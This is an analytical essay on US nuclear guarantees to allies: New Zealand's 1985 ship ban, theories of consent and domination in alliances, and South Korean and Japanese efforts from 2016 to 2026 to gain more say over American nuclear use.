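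### New Zealand turns away a ship

New Zealand had been an American ally since 1951 under the ANZUS treaty, which also includes Australia. In July 1984 its voters elected a Labour government under David Lange, which had promised to keep nuclear weapons out of the country. Lange asked for guarantees that visiting American warships would carry none. The Reagan administration refused, because the US Navy would "neither confirm nor deny" that any ship carried nuclear weapons. An exception for one port would have helped adversaries work out which ships carried them.

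In February 1985 the New Zealand government turned away the USS *Buchanan*, an old destroyer that could carry nuclear weapons but may well have had none aboard. The United States stopped joint exercises and cut back military cooperation. In August 1986 it formally suspended its security obligations to New Zealand. The following year New Zealand's parliament put the ban into law, covering nuclear-powered as well as nuclear-armed ships.

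New Zealand lost the American promise of help, along with exercises, training and much of the military intelligence it had received from the United States. American officials began to call the country a friend rather than an ally. It kept its defence ties with Australia and a reduced role in the intelligence network it shared with Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. Washington imposed no trade sanctions. An official inquiry in 1986 found that most New Zealanders wanted to keep both the ban and the alliance, but Washington did not let them have both. Lange's government won re-election in 1987, and the opposition National Party accepted the ban in 1990.

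The country's location made the loss bearable. New Zealand has no land borders, and its nearest large neighbour, Australia, was friendly, about 2,000 kilometres away and still under the American umbrella. No hostile state had both the means and a plausible reason to invade. The most serious attack on New Zealand's territory in these years came from France, a Western power whose agents sank a Greenpeace protest ship in Auckland harbour in July 1985, and the American guarantee offered no protection against it.

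### Could a more exposed ally have done the same?

Frühling and O'Neil describe New Zealand as the only ally so far unwilling to bear the domestic political costs of the umbrella. They read the American response as an attempt to make an example of it over a fairly minor dispute about its ports. In a later collection, they add that Washington was largely signalling to its Scandinavian allies, some of which were considering anti-nuclear measures.

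A ban alone did not bring this penalty. Japan had one and did not ask what American ships were carrying. Spanish voters chose to stay in NATO in March 1986 on terms that kept nuclear weapons out of Spain, and the United States went on protecting them. The Dutch put off hosting missiles for years without losing anything comparable. New Zealand differed by demanding assurances that would have let it enforce its ban on ships. Allies could limit their part in the nuclear arrangement as long as they did not interfere with how the American navy operated elsewhere.

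New Zealand was freer than South Korea had been a decade earlier, judged by what each would have had if the United States had done nothing. Washington withdrew benefits that it had provided itself, but it did not stop another country from supplying a substitute, as it had when it pressed France over South Korea's reprocessing plant. The treaty was never terminated, and New Zealand could still reverse its policy. This looks like exit, meaning the ability to leave peacefully with bearable consequences.

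An ally bordering the Soviet bloc would have had the same legal freedom to refuse as New Zealand, but refusing would have been much more dangerous. France had been able to leave NATO's command safely in 1966 for reasons that did not apply to West Germany. West Germany did have some security because, as Snyder's point about indirect dependence implies, the United States would have had strong reasons to defend it even after a quarrel. But relying on those reasons would have meant risking the country's survival, a risk New Zealand never faced.

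An ally can face this difficulty even when it is morally permitted to refuse. Rubin argues that an ally may break its duty to defend a partner if its own survival is at stake, or if it reasonably expects imminent entrapment and cannot reduce the danger by voicing its concerns. In his hypothetical example, China threatens a nuclear strike on South Korea only if South Korea joins an American war, and he concludes that South Korea could justifiably stay out. New Zealand's refusal to admit some ships in peacetime was a far smaller act. The allies with the strongest grounds for refusing are often those closest to the enemy, and they would also suffer most if the protector responded by leaving.

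In April 1988, Denmark's parliament voted that the government should remind every visiting warship of the country's ban on nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain warned that this would threaten Denmark's place in NATO's defence plans. The prime minister, Poul Schlüter, called an election over the issue, and the new government settled on a general notice to other countries that did not require any ship to reveal what it carried.

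## After 1991: scholars ask whether allies consent or are dominated

The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, three years after Denmark's quarrel over visiting warships. The Warsaw Pact, its alliance with the communist governments of eastern Europe, had dissolved that July. Kenneth Waltz, a leading American realist, expected NATO to fade too. He reasoned that states form alliances against a threat, and this threat had gone. But the United States kept its commitments in Europe and Asia, and in 1999 NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, all from the former Soviet bloc.

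Few people in Washington questioned this. Schwarz (1994), in *'Cold War' Continuities*, complained that many reports and books had promised bold new thinking about American strategy and then called for the status quo. Scholars who wanted an explanation looked at the relationship between protector and ally rather than at the enemy, and their explanations also bore on whether the allies had been free.

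### Lundestad: an empire by invitation

The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad had already argued in *Empire by Invitation?* (1986) that American expansion just after 1945 was more striking than Soviet expansion, because the Soviet Union had little influence beyond its border areas while American influence reached most of the world. If this was an empire, he thought, western Europeans had largely invited it. In 1948, for example, Ernest Bevin, Britain's foreign secretary, pressed Washington for an Atlantic defence pact.

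An invitation shows that the host country consented at the start, but not whether the United States would withdraw its troops if asked. France asked in 1966, and the American troops were gone by the following spring.

American policy towards European unity was also not what one would expect of an empire, since empires usually gain by keeping their subjects divided. Lundestad writes in *Empire by Integration* that the United States protected its superior role but that its values left Europeans wide scope to organise themselves. Kind masters also leave their slaves some latitude, so a republican would ask whether the Europeans could have insisted on that scope if Washington had changed its mind.

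New Left Review's *NATO's Hegemonic Formula* is less generous. It argues that alliances can be "pacts of restraint", through which a strong power manages its weaker allies, and that NATO has served this purpose since 1949. Both accounts can be true, because a government may invite in a stronger power knowing that this power will manage it.

### Ikenberry: a leader that ties its own hands

The American political scientist G. John Ikenberry explained why a strong state might limit itself in *After Victory* (2001), a study of the settlements that followed major wars. The winner of such a war knows that its lead will shrink. It can exploit the weaker states while the lead lasts, but they will resist, and holding them down is expensive. Or it can accept smaller gains now and set up rules that will still favour it later. The weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them, so they cooperate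 only if it restrains itself in ways they can see.

NATO's joint command and permanent committees provided some of that restraint after 1945. Ikenberry thought democracies were better at making their restraint believable, because foreigners can follow their debates and lobby their politicians.

Realists such as Randall Schweller replied that all great powers use their advantages when it suits them, whatever their form of government. American conduct outside Europe partly supports this reply. In 1965 the United States sent more than 20,000 troops into the Dominican Republic, its ally under the 1947 Rio Treaty, because it feared another communist government like Cuba's. The United States had the same democratic institutions when it showed restraint in Europe, so those institutions cannot fully explain that restraint.

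The United States bound itself in planning, command and budgets, but it left the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president alone. In December 2023, Congress barred presidents from leaving the North Atlantic Treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. That law makes it harder for a president to abandon allies openly, but it cannot make a president fight for them.

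### Lake: protection in exchange for authority

David Lake, another American political scientist, rejected the usual assumption that states always deal with one another without any authority above them. In *Beyond Anarchy*, he treats security institutions as central to patterns of conflict and cooperation. His *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) describes many relationships between strong and weak states as contracts.

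The stronger state supplies security and a stable order. In return, the weaker state recognises the stronger state's authority over some matters, including the right to decide what their agreement leaves open. Neither would accept the terms unless it expected to gain. Hierarchy is a matter of degree, since a government can give up control over its alliances while keeping control over its schools and taxes. Under the umbrella, the most important decision the agreement leaves open is whether to fight a nuclear war.

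Lake needed a way to measure authority, which nobody can observe directly. For security he used two indicators:

- the number of American troops in a country, relative to its population
- the number of alliances the country had that were independent of the United States, where fewer meant more subordination

He measured economic hierarchy by how closely a country tied its currency to the dollar and how much it depended on trade with the United States rather than with other great powers.

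Lake's findings suggest that both sides kept the bargain. States that were more subordinate spent a smaller share of their income on defence, were more open to trade and were more likely to join American-led wars. The United States was more likely to enter a crisis when a subordinate state was involved, even if its own direct interests were small.

However, the measures cannot distinguish a bargain from submission. An ally might spend little on defence because its protector defends it or because its protector forbids a larger army. Hungary in 1955 hosted many Soviet soldiers and had no ally outside the Soviet bloc, so it would have scored high on an equivalent index for Moscow. Lake accepted that his theory might not fit the Soviet Union's relations with its satellites. But to leave out the clearest cases of force, a researcher must already know which hierarchies rest on agreement.

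Lake also largely assumed rather than showed that states had entered these relationships voluntarily. He defended this by arguing that most modern states began in conquest and later became legitimate to their own people, so a violent beginning does not settle whether authority is legitimate now.

### Lanoszka: can the ally leave?

Theorists commonly sort hierarchies by the balance between consent and coercion. The political scientist Alexander Lanoszka, who later wrote a book on the allies that sought nuclear weapons, argues in *Beyond consent and coercion* (2013) that this is conceptually problematic and that domination is a better dividing line.

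Consent is hard to identify when one party is much stronger. A weak state may agree to a demand because it likes the terms or because refusing looks hopeless, and its official statements will read the same either way. Coercion is also a poor measure, because people accept a good deal of it, from taxes to the penalties an alliance may impose on a member that breaks a promise to the others. There is also no obvious amount of coercion at which a benevolent leader becomes an oppressive one. The West German case contains so much pressure and so much agreement that adding them up would not settle what kind of relationship it was.

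Lanoszka also asks whether the stronger state in a hierarchy can assert its supremacy whenever, and possibly however, it pleases, so that the weaker state's freedom depends on the stronger state's preferences. A further question is whether the weaker state can withdraw unilaterally and peacefully. If the stronger state can assert its supremacy at will and the weaker one cannot leave, the relationship is domination, even in years when the stronger state does nothing harsh.

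In a hierarchy without domination, the weaker state delegates to the stronger what Lanoszka, following Pettit, calls "powers of attorney". The protector may press its allies, and even coerce them, but only to reach a goal they have agreed on. The weaker state must also be able to end the contract, by withdrawing or by letting it expire.

Lanoszka applies this to Soviet relations with central and eastern Europe during the Cold War and American relations with western Europe. The Soviet Union claimed a right to intervene wherever it thought communist rule was in danger. The western European governments had asked for American leadership, and France could reject much of it without being punished. Lanoszka's approach therefore classes the Soviet case as domination and the American one as closer to an attorney's authority.

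The comparison is partly convincing, but some American conduct in western Europe did not fit an attorney's role. The CIA secretly funded the Christian Democrats and other anti-communist parties in Italy from 1948 into the 1960s, without Italian voters' authorisation. Nobody knows what the United States would have done if a communist government in Rome had tried to leave NATO.

The comparison with an attorney is even weaker for nuclear weapons. A client who dislikes what her lawyer has done can dismiss him the next day. An ally has no such remedy after a nuclear exchange, so it would need control before a launch, which a right to leave the alliance the following year does not provide.

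The protector also has the right to leave. Since 1969 any party to the North Atlantic Treaty has been able to withdraw a year after giving notice, and the American treaties with Japan and South Korea have similar clauses. These clauses keep an ally from being trapped in the alliance, but they also let the protector lawfully abandon it.

### Pettit on free states, and threats that are unlikely

Pettit's account of free states connects Lanoszka's distinction to broader goals. In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), he proposed that peoples who already live under representative governments should aim to arrange their dealings so that none dominates another, and to help less fortunate peoples gain representative governments. He also argued that a stronger party can control a weaker party's choices without interfering in them. If the stronger party watches what the weaker one does and would step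 in against a choice it disliked, the weaker party acts only with its permission. Pettit calls this form of control invigilation.

In *Republican International Relations*, Wood thinks people can be free from domination only if all nations are so equal in power that none can impose its will on another without penalty, or if a global sovereign protects the weak ones. Neither condition is met, and a nuclear umbrella is an attempt to manage without them.

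Even equality might not prevent domination. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt argued in *Domination without Inequality?* (2018) that two parties can dominate each other, and he used nuclear deterrence as an example. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other. Each had good reason to hold back, but neither controlled the other's decision. A critic might answer that a reliable penalty is itself a form of control. The disagreement matters for alliances because an ally can also hurt its protector, by closing bases, building a bomb or starting a war that the protector must join. On Schmidt's view, such an ally gains some power over its protector but is still subject to the protector's power.

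American presidents have kept their commitments for decades, so a defender of the umbrella may object that abandonment is too unlikely to affect anybody's freedom. According to *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, Pettit's answer depends on whether somebody already has the power to interfere. If they do, even an unlikely use of it counts against freedom. If they might acquire it one day, that possibility counts only if it is sufficiently probable. An American president already has the power to withhold protection. On Pettit's view, then, cutting the chance of abandonment from 20% to 1% makes the ally safer without making it free. Healey's remark that a small chance of retaliation can deter an enemy similarly gives weight to an unlikely event.

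Threats that seem remote can also become more likely. Few Danes in 1991 would have worried about an American threat to their territory. By 2025 *The Republican Moment*, on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, listed Greenland and Ukraine as democracies whose self-determination great powers were free to threaten.

In replying to Gaus's missile-owning general, *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* also specifies the missing safeguards, including rules on who may hold weapons, international tracking of old warheads and systems that warn people of an attack. For an ally, the equivalent would be a rule that slows down a withdrawal of protection, or a body that can stop a launch. The article notes that the more firmly a society fixes such safeguards in place, the less its citizens can decide. A guarantee that no president or Congress could ever withdraw would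 protect the allies by taking the decision away from American voters.

Some republicans define domination by the rules and institutions that place one party below another, rather than by possibilities. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, defends a structural account of this kind against the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who had criticised the republican view. The general has missiles but no recognised rank over his potential victims. An umbrella comes with bases, alliance treaties and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. On a structural account, the umbrella therefore looks more like domination than the general's position does.

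### Five questions for any protector

These arguments can be reduced to five questions about a relationship between a protector and an ally.

1. Is the protector's power checked?
2. Does the ally have a say in how the protector uses it?
3. Can the ally leave peacefully and at a bearable cost?
4. Does the protector need the ally's cooperation?
5. Is another protector available?

The questions about checks and leaving come from Lanoszka's tests. The question about the ally's say comes from Ikenberry's account, and the one about whether the protector needs its ally comes from Snyder's account of dependence. The question about another protector comes from the South Korean case, where Washington's pressure on France mattered because France was the alternative supplier. A protector will usually treat its ally better if it needs the ally or if the ally could turn to another protector, but only checks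 and a real say give the ally anything it can claim as a right.

| | NATO host since 1969 | Japan, 1970–1991 | South Korea, 1970–1991 | Hungary, 1956 | Czechoslovakia, 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power checked? | Partly | Partly | Little | No | No |
| A say? | In planning, not launch | Private and limited | Very little | Moscow ignored it | Moscow ignored it |
| Can leave? | Yes, at a high price if exposed | Yes, at a high price | In law, at great danger | Tried and failed | Did not try |
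| Cooperation needed? | Yes | Yes | Somewhat | Mainly territory | Mainly territory |
| Another protector? | Britain or France, weakly | No | No | No | No |

After 1950 the United States found western Europe hard to control. Dobson and Marsh point out in *US Europe 1950–89* that it could not topple inconvenient leaders there or decide outcomes with economic aid. It could still use its bases rather freely. The international relations blog Duck of Minerva cites the secret transfer of terrorism suspects as evidence that the United States could act from those bases without restraint from European law, often with the complicity of its NATO partners. The law does not restrain either government when the host helps its protector evade it.

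South Korea had fewer protections. An American general had held operational control of most of its armed forces since 1950, and Seoul regained peacetime control only in 1994.

The Soviet leaders were even freer, because nothing outside their own group prevented them from changing their minds. On 30 October 1956, a week into an uprising in Budapest, Moscow published a declaration offering to discuss withdrawing its troops from Hungary. The next day the same leaders decided to invade.

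Consultation alone does not sharply distinguish NATO from the Soviet bloc. Before the invasion of Hungary, Khrushchev travelled to sound out other communist governments. In the summer of 1968, Soviet leaders held two rounds of talks with Alexander Dubček, the Czechoslovak party leader, who had ended press censorship and promised further reform. They invaded in August, less than three weeks after the second round. A NATO country that hosted nuclear weapons and sat in the Nuclear Planning Group had no vote on their use either, but it could refuse to host them without being invaded, which gave its opinion some weight in meetings.

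The treaty texts are poor evidence of how free allies were to leave. Both the North Atlantic Treaty and the Warsaw Pact bound their members for an initial twenty years, so neither gave a member a legal way out in 1956. Hungary's prime minister, Imre Nagy, declared on 1 November that his country was leaving the Pact, in response to the arrival of fresh Soviet troops. Soviet forces attacked Budapest three days later. Some 2,500 Hungarians died in the fighting, and a Hungarian court under the new government had Nagy executed in 1958.

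Dubček had learned from this and kept promising that Czechoslovakia would stay in the alliance, but the promise did not save his reforms. So the power to act at will can amount to domination even when the weaker state never tries to leave.

Albania formally left the Warsaw Pact in September 1968, and the Soviet Union let it go. Like New Zealand, it could risk a quarrel with its protector partly because of its location, since it bordered no other Pact member. A NATO host on the front line had a safer legal way out than Hungary, but leaving would in practice have been more dangerous for it than for Albania, because of the enemy rather than the protector.

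Being needed helps an ally only if the protector needs something that the ally can withhold. The United States wanted German soldiers, Japanese bases and European factories, all of which were more useful when the allies cooperated willingly. The Soviet Union wanted Hungary and Czechoslovakia mainly as a buffer against the West. An army can hold a buffer without local goodwill, so Moscow's need made the two countries less free. South Korea was somewhere between these cases, since Washington valued stability on the peninsula but twice planned to reduce its forces there over Seoul's objections.

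Yugoslavia and Albania found other protectors when they broke with Moscow. Yugoslavia, which broke away in 1948, soon received American economic and military aid, and Albania turned to China. Hungary had no other protector, since Dulles announced during its 1956 uprising that the United States did not regard the eastern European nations as potential military allies.

Japan and South Korea had no second protector either, and American policy against the spread of nuclear weapons helped keep it that way. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* discusses an economic parallel, the oil exporters' cartel OPEC, which can raise prices on countries that have no control over it. The article accepts that this power makes people less free, and adds that competition can restrain it but is too fragile to rely on alone.

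### Three objections to calling it consent

One objection is that a state that joins an alliance because it fears invasion has not made a free choice. The best reply is that it matters whether the protector is also the source of the threat. A shopkeeper who hires a guard after several burglaries has made a sensible decision in a bad situation, but one who pays a gang to leave him alone has been coerced. The United States did not create the Soviet army that its allies feared, whereas the Soviet Union was both Hungary's protector and the main danger to it.

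The reply is weaker where the protector itself removed the alternatives, as it did by blocking the West German and South Korean bombs. The objection is harder to sustain in Europe after 1991, because the allies stayed even though the danger had shrunk. Three countries that had escaped one protector's alliance also applied to join the other's. A sceptic could still argue that forty years of protection had left the older allies without forces of their own.

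Parliaments in the allied democracies ratified the treaties, and Spaniards and New Zealanders showed that voters could change the terms. But voters had little chance to judge the nuclear arrangements, as the Okinawa minute shows, and NATO governments still generally decline to confirm which bases hold American bombs. In the allied dictatorships, the government did not represent the public.

*The Domination of States* extends Pettit's concern beyond representative states. It holds that outside domination affects at least a people's constitutive power, meaning their ability to decide what kind of state they will have. By that standard, South Korea eventually fared better than Hungary. In 1987 mass protests forced South Korea's military rulers to accept a direct presidential election, and the United States urged them not to use the army. In Hungary, Nagy had promised multiparty elections, but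 the Soviet invasion prevented them for more than thirty years. The South Korean result depended on American policy at the time. In 1980, when troops killed protesters in Gwangju, the United States had kept working with the general responsible.

An agreement between a protector and its ally cannot bind people outside the alliance. A nuclear war over Berlin would have spread fallout across neutral Austria and Switzerland, whose citizens had no seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group and no alliance membership to give up. The umbrella has already harmed some outsiders. Between 1946 and 1958 the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, which it governed under a United Nations trusteeship and whose people had no vote in American elections.

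Defenders answer that outsiders gain too, because the great powers have not fought each other and fewer states have nuclear weapons than would otherwise. The evidence that guarantees restrain allies gives this some support. But these benefits do not give outsiders any control. The objection also changes the position of the allies, because they help to threaten people who have even less say than they do. In exchange, the outsiders obtained Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which all the parties, including the nuclear-armed ones, promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but set no deadline.

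## 2016–2026: South Korea and Japan press for more say

North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and first tested a nuclear device in 2006. For about ten years its weapons endangered South Korea and Japan but not the American mainland. In 2017 it tested missiles with enough range to reach the United States. General Gregory Guillot, then the officer responsible for defending North America, testified in 2024 that two newer types could probably carry a nuclear warhead to any part of the country, according to *Anxious and Indispensable* (Costlow 2025), a paper for an American defence institute. South Korea now had the doubt that de Gaulle had raised with Kennedy in 1961, about whether the United States would risk its own cities to defend an ally.

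China's arsenal has grown too, from about 260 warheads in 2016 to about 600 in 2025 by SIPRI's estimates. Sohn (2026) points out in *Redesigning Extended Deterrence in the Third Nuclear Age* that American forces are limited and must deter Russia, China and North Korea at the same time. South Koreans worry that North Korea might attack while the United States was fighting China over Taiwan.

American presidents added to the doubt. Donald Trump said as a candidate in 2016 that Japan and South Korea might be better off with their own nuclear weapons. After meeting the North Korean leader, Kim Jong-un, in June 2018, he suspended large military exercises with South Korea without telling Seoul first. Barack Obama and Joe Biden worried the allies because both hoped eventually to declare that American nuclear weapons exist only to deter or answer a nuclear attack. South Korean officials objected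 because North Korea could also devastate Seoul with chemical weapons and artillery. Neither president made that declaration.

### What each side gave in 2023

In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. Park Chung-hee had issued a similar warning in 1975. Unlike Park, Yoon had no secret weapons programme, but the South Korean public supported the idea. On 26 April he and Biden adopted the Washington Declaration.

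Yoon dropped his talk of a South Korean bomb. VOA (2023), the US government's international broadcaster, reported that he expressed "full confidence" in the American commitment and accepted an "enduring reliance" on American nuclear weapons. He also reaffirmed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea was already a member, so this added no legal duty, but it made breaking the promise more embarrassing. Hans Kristensen, who tracks the world's nuclear arsenals, told VOA that the main American aim was probably to reduce South Korean interest in having its own bomb.

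Biden promised to make every effort to consult Seoul before using nuclear weapons on the Korean peninsula. The two governments set up a Nuclear Consultative Group, and the United States agreed to make its deployments of nuclear-capable forces to the area more visible. In July 2023 an American submarine armed with nuclear missiles docked in Busan, the first such visit since 1981.

Biden did not agree to bring back the nuclear weapons that the United States had removed from South Korea in 1991. *Korea and the U.S. adopt joint declaration, form Nuclear Consultative Group*, from the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, highlights a pledge of "deeper, cooperative decision-making on nuclear deterrence". Yoon's deputy security adviser said South Koreans would feel they were in effect sharing American nuclear weapons. A senior American official rejected that reading a day after the summit,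 according to The Korea Times' *Washington Declaration will help deter NK threat but not 'nuclear sharing' agreement* (2023). South Korea would not host American nuclear bombs, and its pilots would not deliver them.

The promise of consultation resembles the one Eisenhower gave Britain about submarines in 1960, and it also leaves the president to judge whether there is time to consult.

### How the Nuclear Consultative Group works

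NATO's Nuclear Planning Group is made up of defence ministers, while the US-South Korean group consists of defence, foreign affairs and intelligence officials. According to Aju Daily, a South Korean news outlet, the plan in 2023 was for officials of assistant-secretary rank to meet four times a year and report to the two presidents.

The group was meant to meet four times a year but has met about half as often. It first met in Seoul on 18 July 2023, and the South Korean defence ministry announced a seventh meeting for 7–8 December 2026 in Washington, by which time the original schedule would have produced about fourteen. Both countries changed presidents in the eleven months between the fourth meeting, in January 2025, and the fifth. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on N.K. nuclear deterrence* (2026) shows that the American delegation leader is now a deputy assistant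 secretary, a rank below the original plan. In June 2026 the officials agreed to report their results to the two defence ministers.

The group's main product is a set of guidelines for nuclear deterrence and operations on the peninsula, which the governments signed in July 2024 and have kept secret. The Korea Times (2024) reported that they were the two governments' first operational guidelines to state formally that the United States may answer a North Korean nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. Yoon's deputy security adviser went further, saying that American nuclear weapons were "specifically being assigned to missions on the Korean Peninsula" (Arab News, *US, South Korea sign nuclear guideline strategy*). Costlow reads the public statement more cautiously, as leaving a president free not to respond with nuclear weapons, although many South Korean experts want a declaration that he would.

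The guidelines also cover what the two governments call conventional-nuclear integration. South Korean forces would support an American nuclear mission with intelligence, air defence and precision strikes, much as some NATO allies without a nuclear role would fly escorts for those that have one. To do this, South Korean officers would need to know something about American plans. But Sohn, who teaches at South Korea's national defence university, writes that the choice of targets, the order of strikes and the point at which nuclear use would begin remain "exclusively American".

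At the sixth meeting, in Seoul in June 2026, officials reviewed this work along with information sharing, exercises, public messages and procedures for consulting in a nuclear crisis, according to VOA's *미한 핵협의그룹, 북한 비핵화 목표 재확인* (2026). They also signed rules to protect the information they exchange. The United States will not share sensitive plans without such rules.

The group's public statements have followed American diplomacy. Its December 2025 statement, unlike all earlier ones, did not mention North Korea or the aim of ending its nuclear programme. ABC Color's *Seúl y Washington reincorporan la desnuclearización norcoreana a un informe nuclear clave* (2026) reports speculation that the governments did not want to spoil a possible meeting between Trump and Kim. The June 2026 statement restored the aim, but it was missing again from the readouts of an August meeting between the two countries'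 top diplomats, according to The Japan Times' *North Korea's denuclearization absent from readouts of latest U.S.-South Korea talks* (2026). South Koreans have long feared that Washington would settle for a freeze that stopped North Korea's longest-range missiles but left the shorter-range ones in place.

### What South Koreans tell pollsters

Most South Koreans say they support their country developing its own nuclear weapons when pollsters simply ask whether they support or oppose it. In 2025, two years after the Washington Declaration, 76% were in favour in a poll by the Asan Institute, a research centre in Seoul. That was the highest figure since the institute began asking in 2010.

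In 2023, the government-funded Korea Institute for National Unification asked South Koreans whether their country should have nuclear weapons if North Korea did not give up its own, and 60% agreed. Support dropped below 40% when they were asked to consider possible consequences, including economic sanctions and the end of the American alliance.

| What the pollster asked | Year | Answers |
|---|---|---|
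| Should South Korea develop its own nuclear weapons? (Asan Institute) | 2025 | 76% in favour |
| Should it have them if North Korea keeps its own? (Korea Institute for National Unification) | 2023 | 60% in favour |
| The same, with possible costs named | 2023 | Under 40% in favour |
| Nuclear weapons or American troops, if you had to choose? (Korea Institute for National Unification) | 2023 | 34% weapons, 50% troops |
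| The same choice | 2024 | 45% weapons, 40% troops |

Neither the high nor the low figure shows the public's settled opinion. Someone who says yes without having considered sanctions may be expressing fear of North Korea, while a question that lists only a bomb's drawbacks pushes people towards no. A December 2021 survey for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found 71% in favour, and naming penalties changed relatively few supporters' minds. The shift between 2023 and 2024 in the choice between weapons and troops is harder to explain by wording, because the institute offered the same choice both times.

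South Korean elites are less supportive of a national bomb than the public is. In a 2024 survey of officials, politicians, scholars and business leaders by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, 34% favoured one and 53% did not. Still, public support gives a South Korean president something to bargain with. Yoon could tell Biden that he was holding back a popular demand.

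### Who commands in a war

South Korea also lacks full control of its own forces. It commands them in peacetime, but in a war they would fight under a combined command led by an American four-star general. After a transfer of wartime control, a South Korean general would lead that command, but the American president would still control American nuclear weapons.

The two governments agreed on the transfer in 2007 and have repeatedly put it off, sometimes because conservative governments in Seoul asked for more time. Since 2015 it has depended on conditions instead of a date. The allies are in the second of three stages of verifying whether South Korea can lead. Seoul says its forces have met the requirements for this stage, but Washington disagrees.

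In October 2026 the American commander in Korea, General Xavier Brunson, said that North Korea's missile tests and changes in the allies' war plan called for "new standards". The Korea Times' *Seoul sticks to existing agreement on OPCON transfer* (2026) reports that South Korea's defence ministry held to the 2015 agreement and had not decided whether to accept new conditions. Seoul hopes to take operational control by 2028, while Brunson has mentioned early 2029.

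Ministers were supposed to choose a target year for the transfer of wartime operational control at their annual security meeting in the autumn, but they postponed the meeting to early 2027. The meeting last slipped into a new year in 1998. After meeting in the Philippines on 28 October, the defence ministers spoke of a "timely" transfer, whereas earlier statements had used "expedite", according to The Korea Times' *Korea seeks 'top-down' approach with US for breakthrough in OPCON transfer* (2026). The South Korean ministry denied that this meant a delay, and the two ministers planned further talks in Washington in December.

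Who may change the conditions matters more than the gap between the two target dates, which is only about a year. If the protector can revise the standard each time the ally comes close to meeting it, the ally's right to take back control of its forces depends on the protector's goodwill. But if the threat has changed, keeping an old standard could leave South Korea with a command that cannot do its job.

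South Koreans disagree about whether it is riskier to take over command from the United States or to wait. An American general at the head of the combined command makes it harder for the United States to stand aside, as the tripwire troops do, and many conservatives fear losing that. Kim (2026), in *Beyond sovereignty*, argues that waiting has become riskier. The Trump administration has described its support for South Korea as "decisive but more limited", which probably means aircraft and ships but few extra soldiers. If war came, South Korean generals would then have to run a land war that their country had never prepared to command.

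### How allies arm themselves under the umbrella

Allies without nuclear weapons can still decide what their own forces are for. Kwon, in *Explaining Allied Military Postures*, a 2025 doctoral thesis at MIT, asks how they make that choice while relying on the American umbrella. It sorts their peacetime military postures into four types according to

- the weapons they buy
- their plans for using them
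- how much risk of escalation they accept
- how closely they work with American forces, including nuclear ones

Kwon's thesis argues that an ally's choice depends mainly on its adversary, particularly the danger of strikes from a distance and of invasion. It compares Japan with South Korea after the Cold War, and West Germany with Norway in the 1970s and 1980s. Japan, an island country, has less to fear from invasion than South Korea. Pairing similar allies makes it easier to rule out other explanations, though four cases cannot show how common the pattern is. Kwon drew on interviews, archives and sources in several languages.

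South Korea has built conventional missiles and aircraft to attack North Korea's nuclear forces, and Jung Jae Kwon knows of no other country with such a strategy. In *IGCC Postdoc Jung Jae Kwon Talks War, Peace, and Nukes* (2025), he calls it risky because it could speed up escalation in a crisis, and says Seoul accepts the risk under the protection of the US nuclear umbrella. He also says European countries could not copy the strategy against Russia.

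This posture gives South Korea some power over its protector. A South Korean strike on North Korean launchers could start a nuclear war that the United States would find very hard to avoid, so in this case the protector has to fear entrapment. Costlow reports that South Korean officials favour disproportionate responses to North Korean provocations, while American officials prefer milder ones. Wartime command by an American general therefore helps Washington restrain South Korea, as well as guaranteeing American protection to Seoul.

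Seoul is also gaining some of the technology it went without for decades. Trump approved its plan for nuclear-powered submarines in October 2025, and South Korea began a project the following May to build at least three by the late 2030s. Washington said it would support steps towards civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, which would bring the country closer to the latency Japan has had since the 1970s.

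Kwon does not think visits and treaties will satisfy such allies. In Zimmerman's *Jung Jae Kwon*, a profile from Kwon's time as a student, Kwon says that allies want enough capability to win once a conflict begins, and might try to build nuclear weapons if the United States does not provide that capability.

### Japan's dialogue and its secret guidelines

Japan has asked for less than South Korea, and more quietly. Around 2010, American and Japanese officials began regular talks on nuclear matters, called the Extended Deterrence Dialogue. They usually meet twice a year, visit American nuclear bases and submarines, and work through hypothetical crises. In July 2024, ministers met for the first time specifically to discuss extended deterrence.

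In December 2024 the two governments announced guidelines for extended deterrence but did not publish the text. They say the guidelines strengthen procedures for consultation and communication, coordinate public messages, and cover how Japan's own forces support American deterrence. Japanese newspapers reported that the document also lets Tokyo pass on its views about American nuclear use through the alliance's existing channel for coordinating operations. If so, Japan now has a written procedure for giving its views, which it lacked when Sato promised in advance to agree to the return of nuclear weapons to Okinawa.

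### Japan debates its ban on bringing weapons in

Shortly before Sanae Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025, she published a book criticising the third of Japan's non-nuclear principles, which bans letting nuclear weapons into the country. She thought the ban unrealistic for a country that depends on American nuclear deterrence, according to haqqin.az's *Япония держит равнение на Францию и Финляндию* (2026), an Azerbaijani report that draws on Kyodo News. In office she avoided the question in public, but in late 2025 she urged colleagues in closed meetings to review the principles.

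The review became part of a revision of Japan's three main security documents, due by the end of 2026. In June the junior party in her coalition called for a "realistic review" of the ban. From July the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, argued for a debate without taboos, pointing to Finland, whose parliament had just lifted its own ban on nuclear weapons. Nobukatsu Kanehara, a former senior official, says in The Japan Times' *Japan port call by a nuclear-armed ship would help deter China* (2026) that Japan should revise the principle.

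By November the government had settled on a smaller change. It planned to keep all three principles but add an exception allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency. A senior official told reporters on 10 November that the ruling parties would discuss the exact wording, according to Xinhua's *Senior Japanese official calls for allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies* (2026), a Chinese state report based on Kyodo. The two parties began talks the same day. A draft later that month still contained the exception, and an official of the main governing party called a clear definition only "one option", according to Global Times' *LDP floats nuclear-powered submarine plan, sparking concerns over Japan's remilitarization* (2026), also from Chinese state media.

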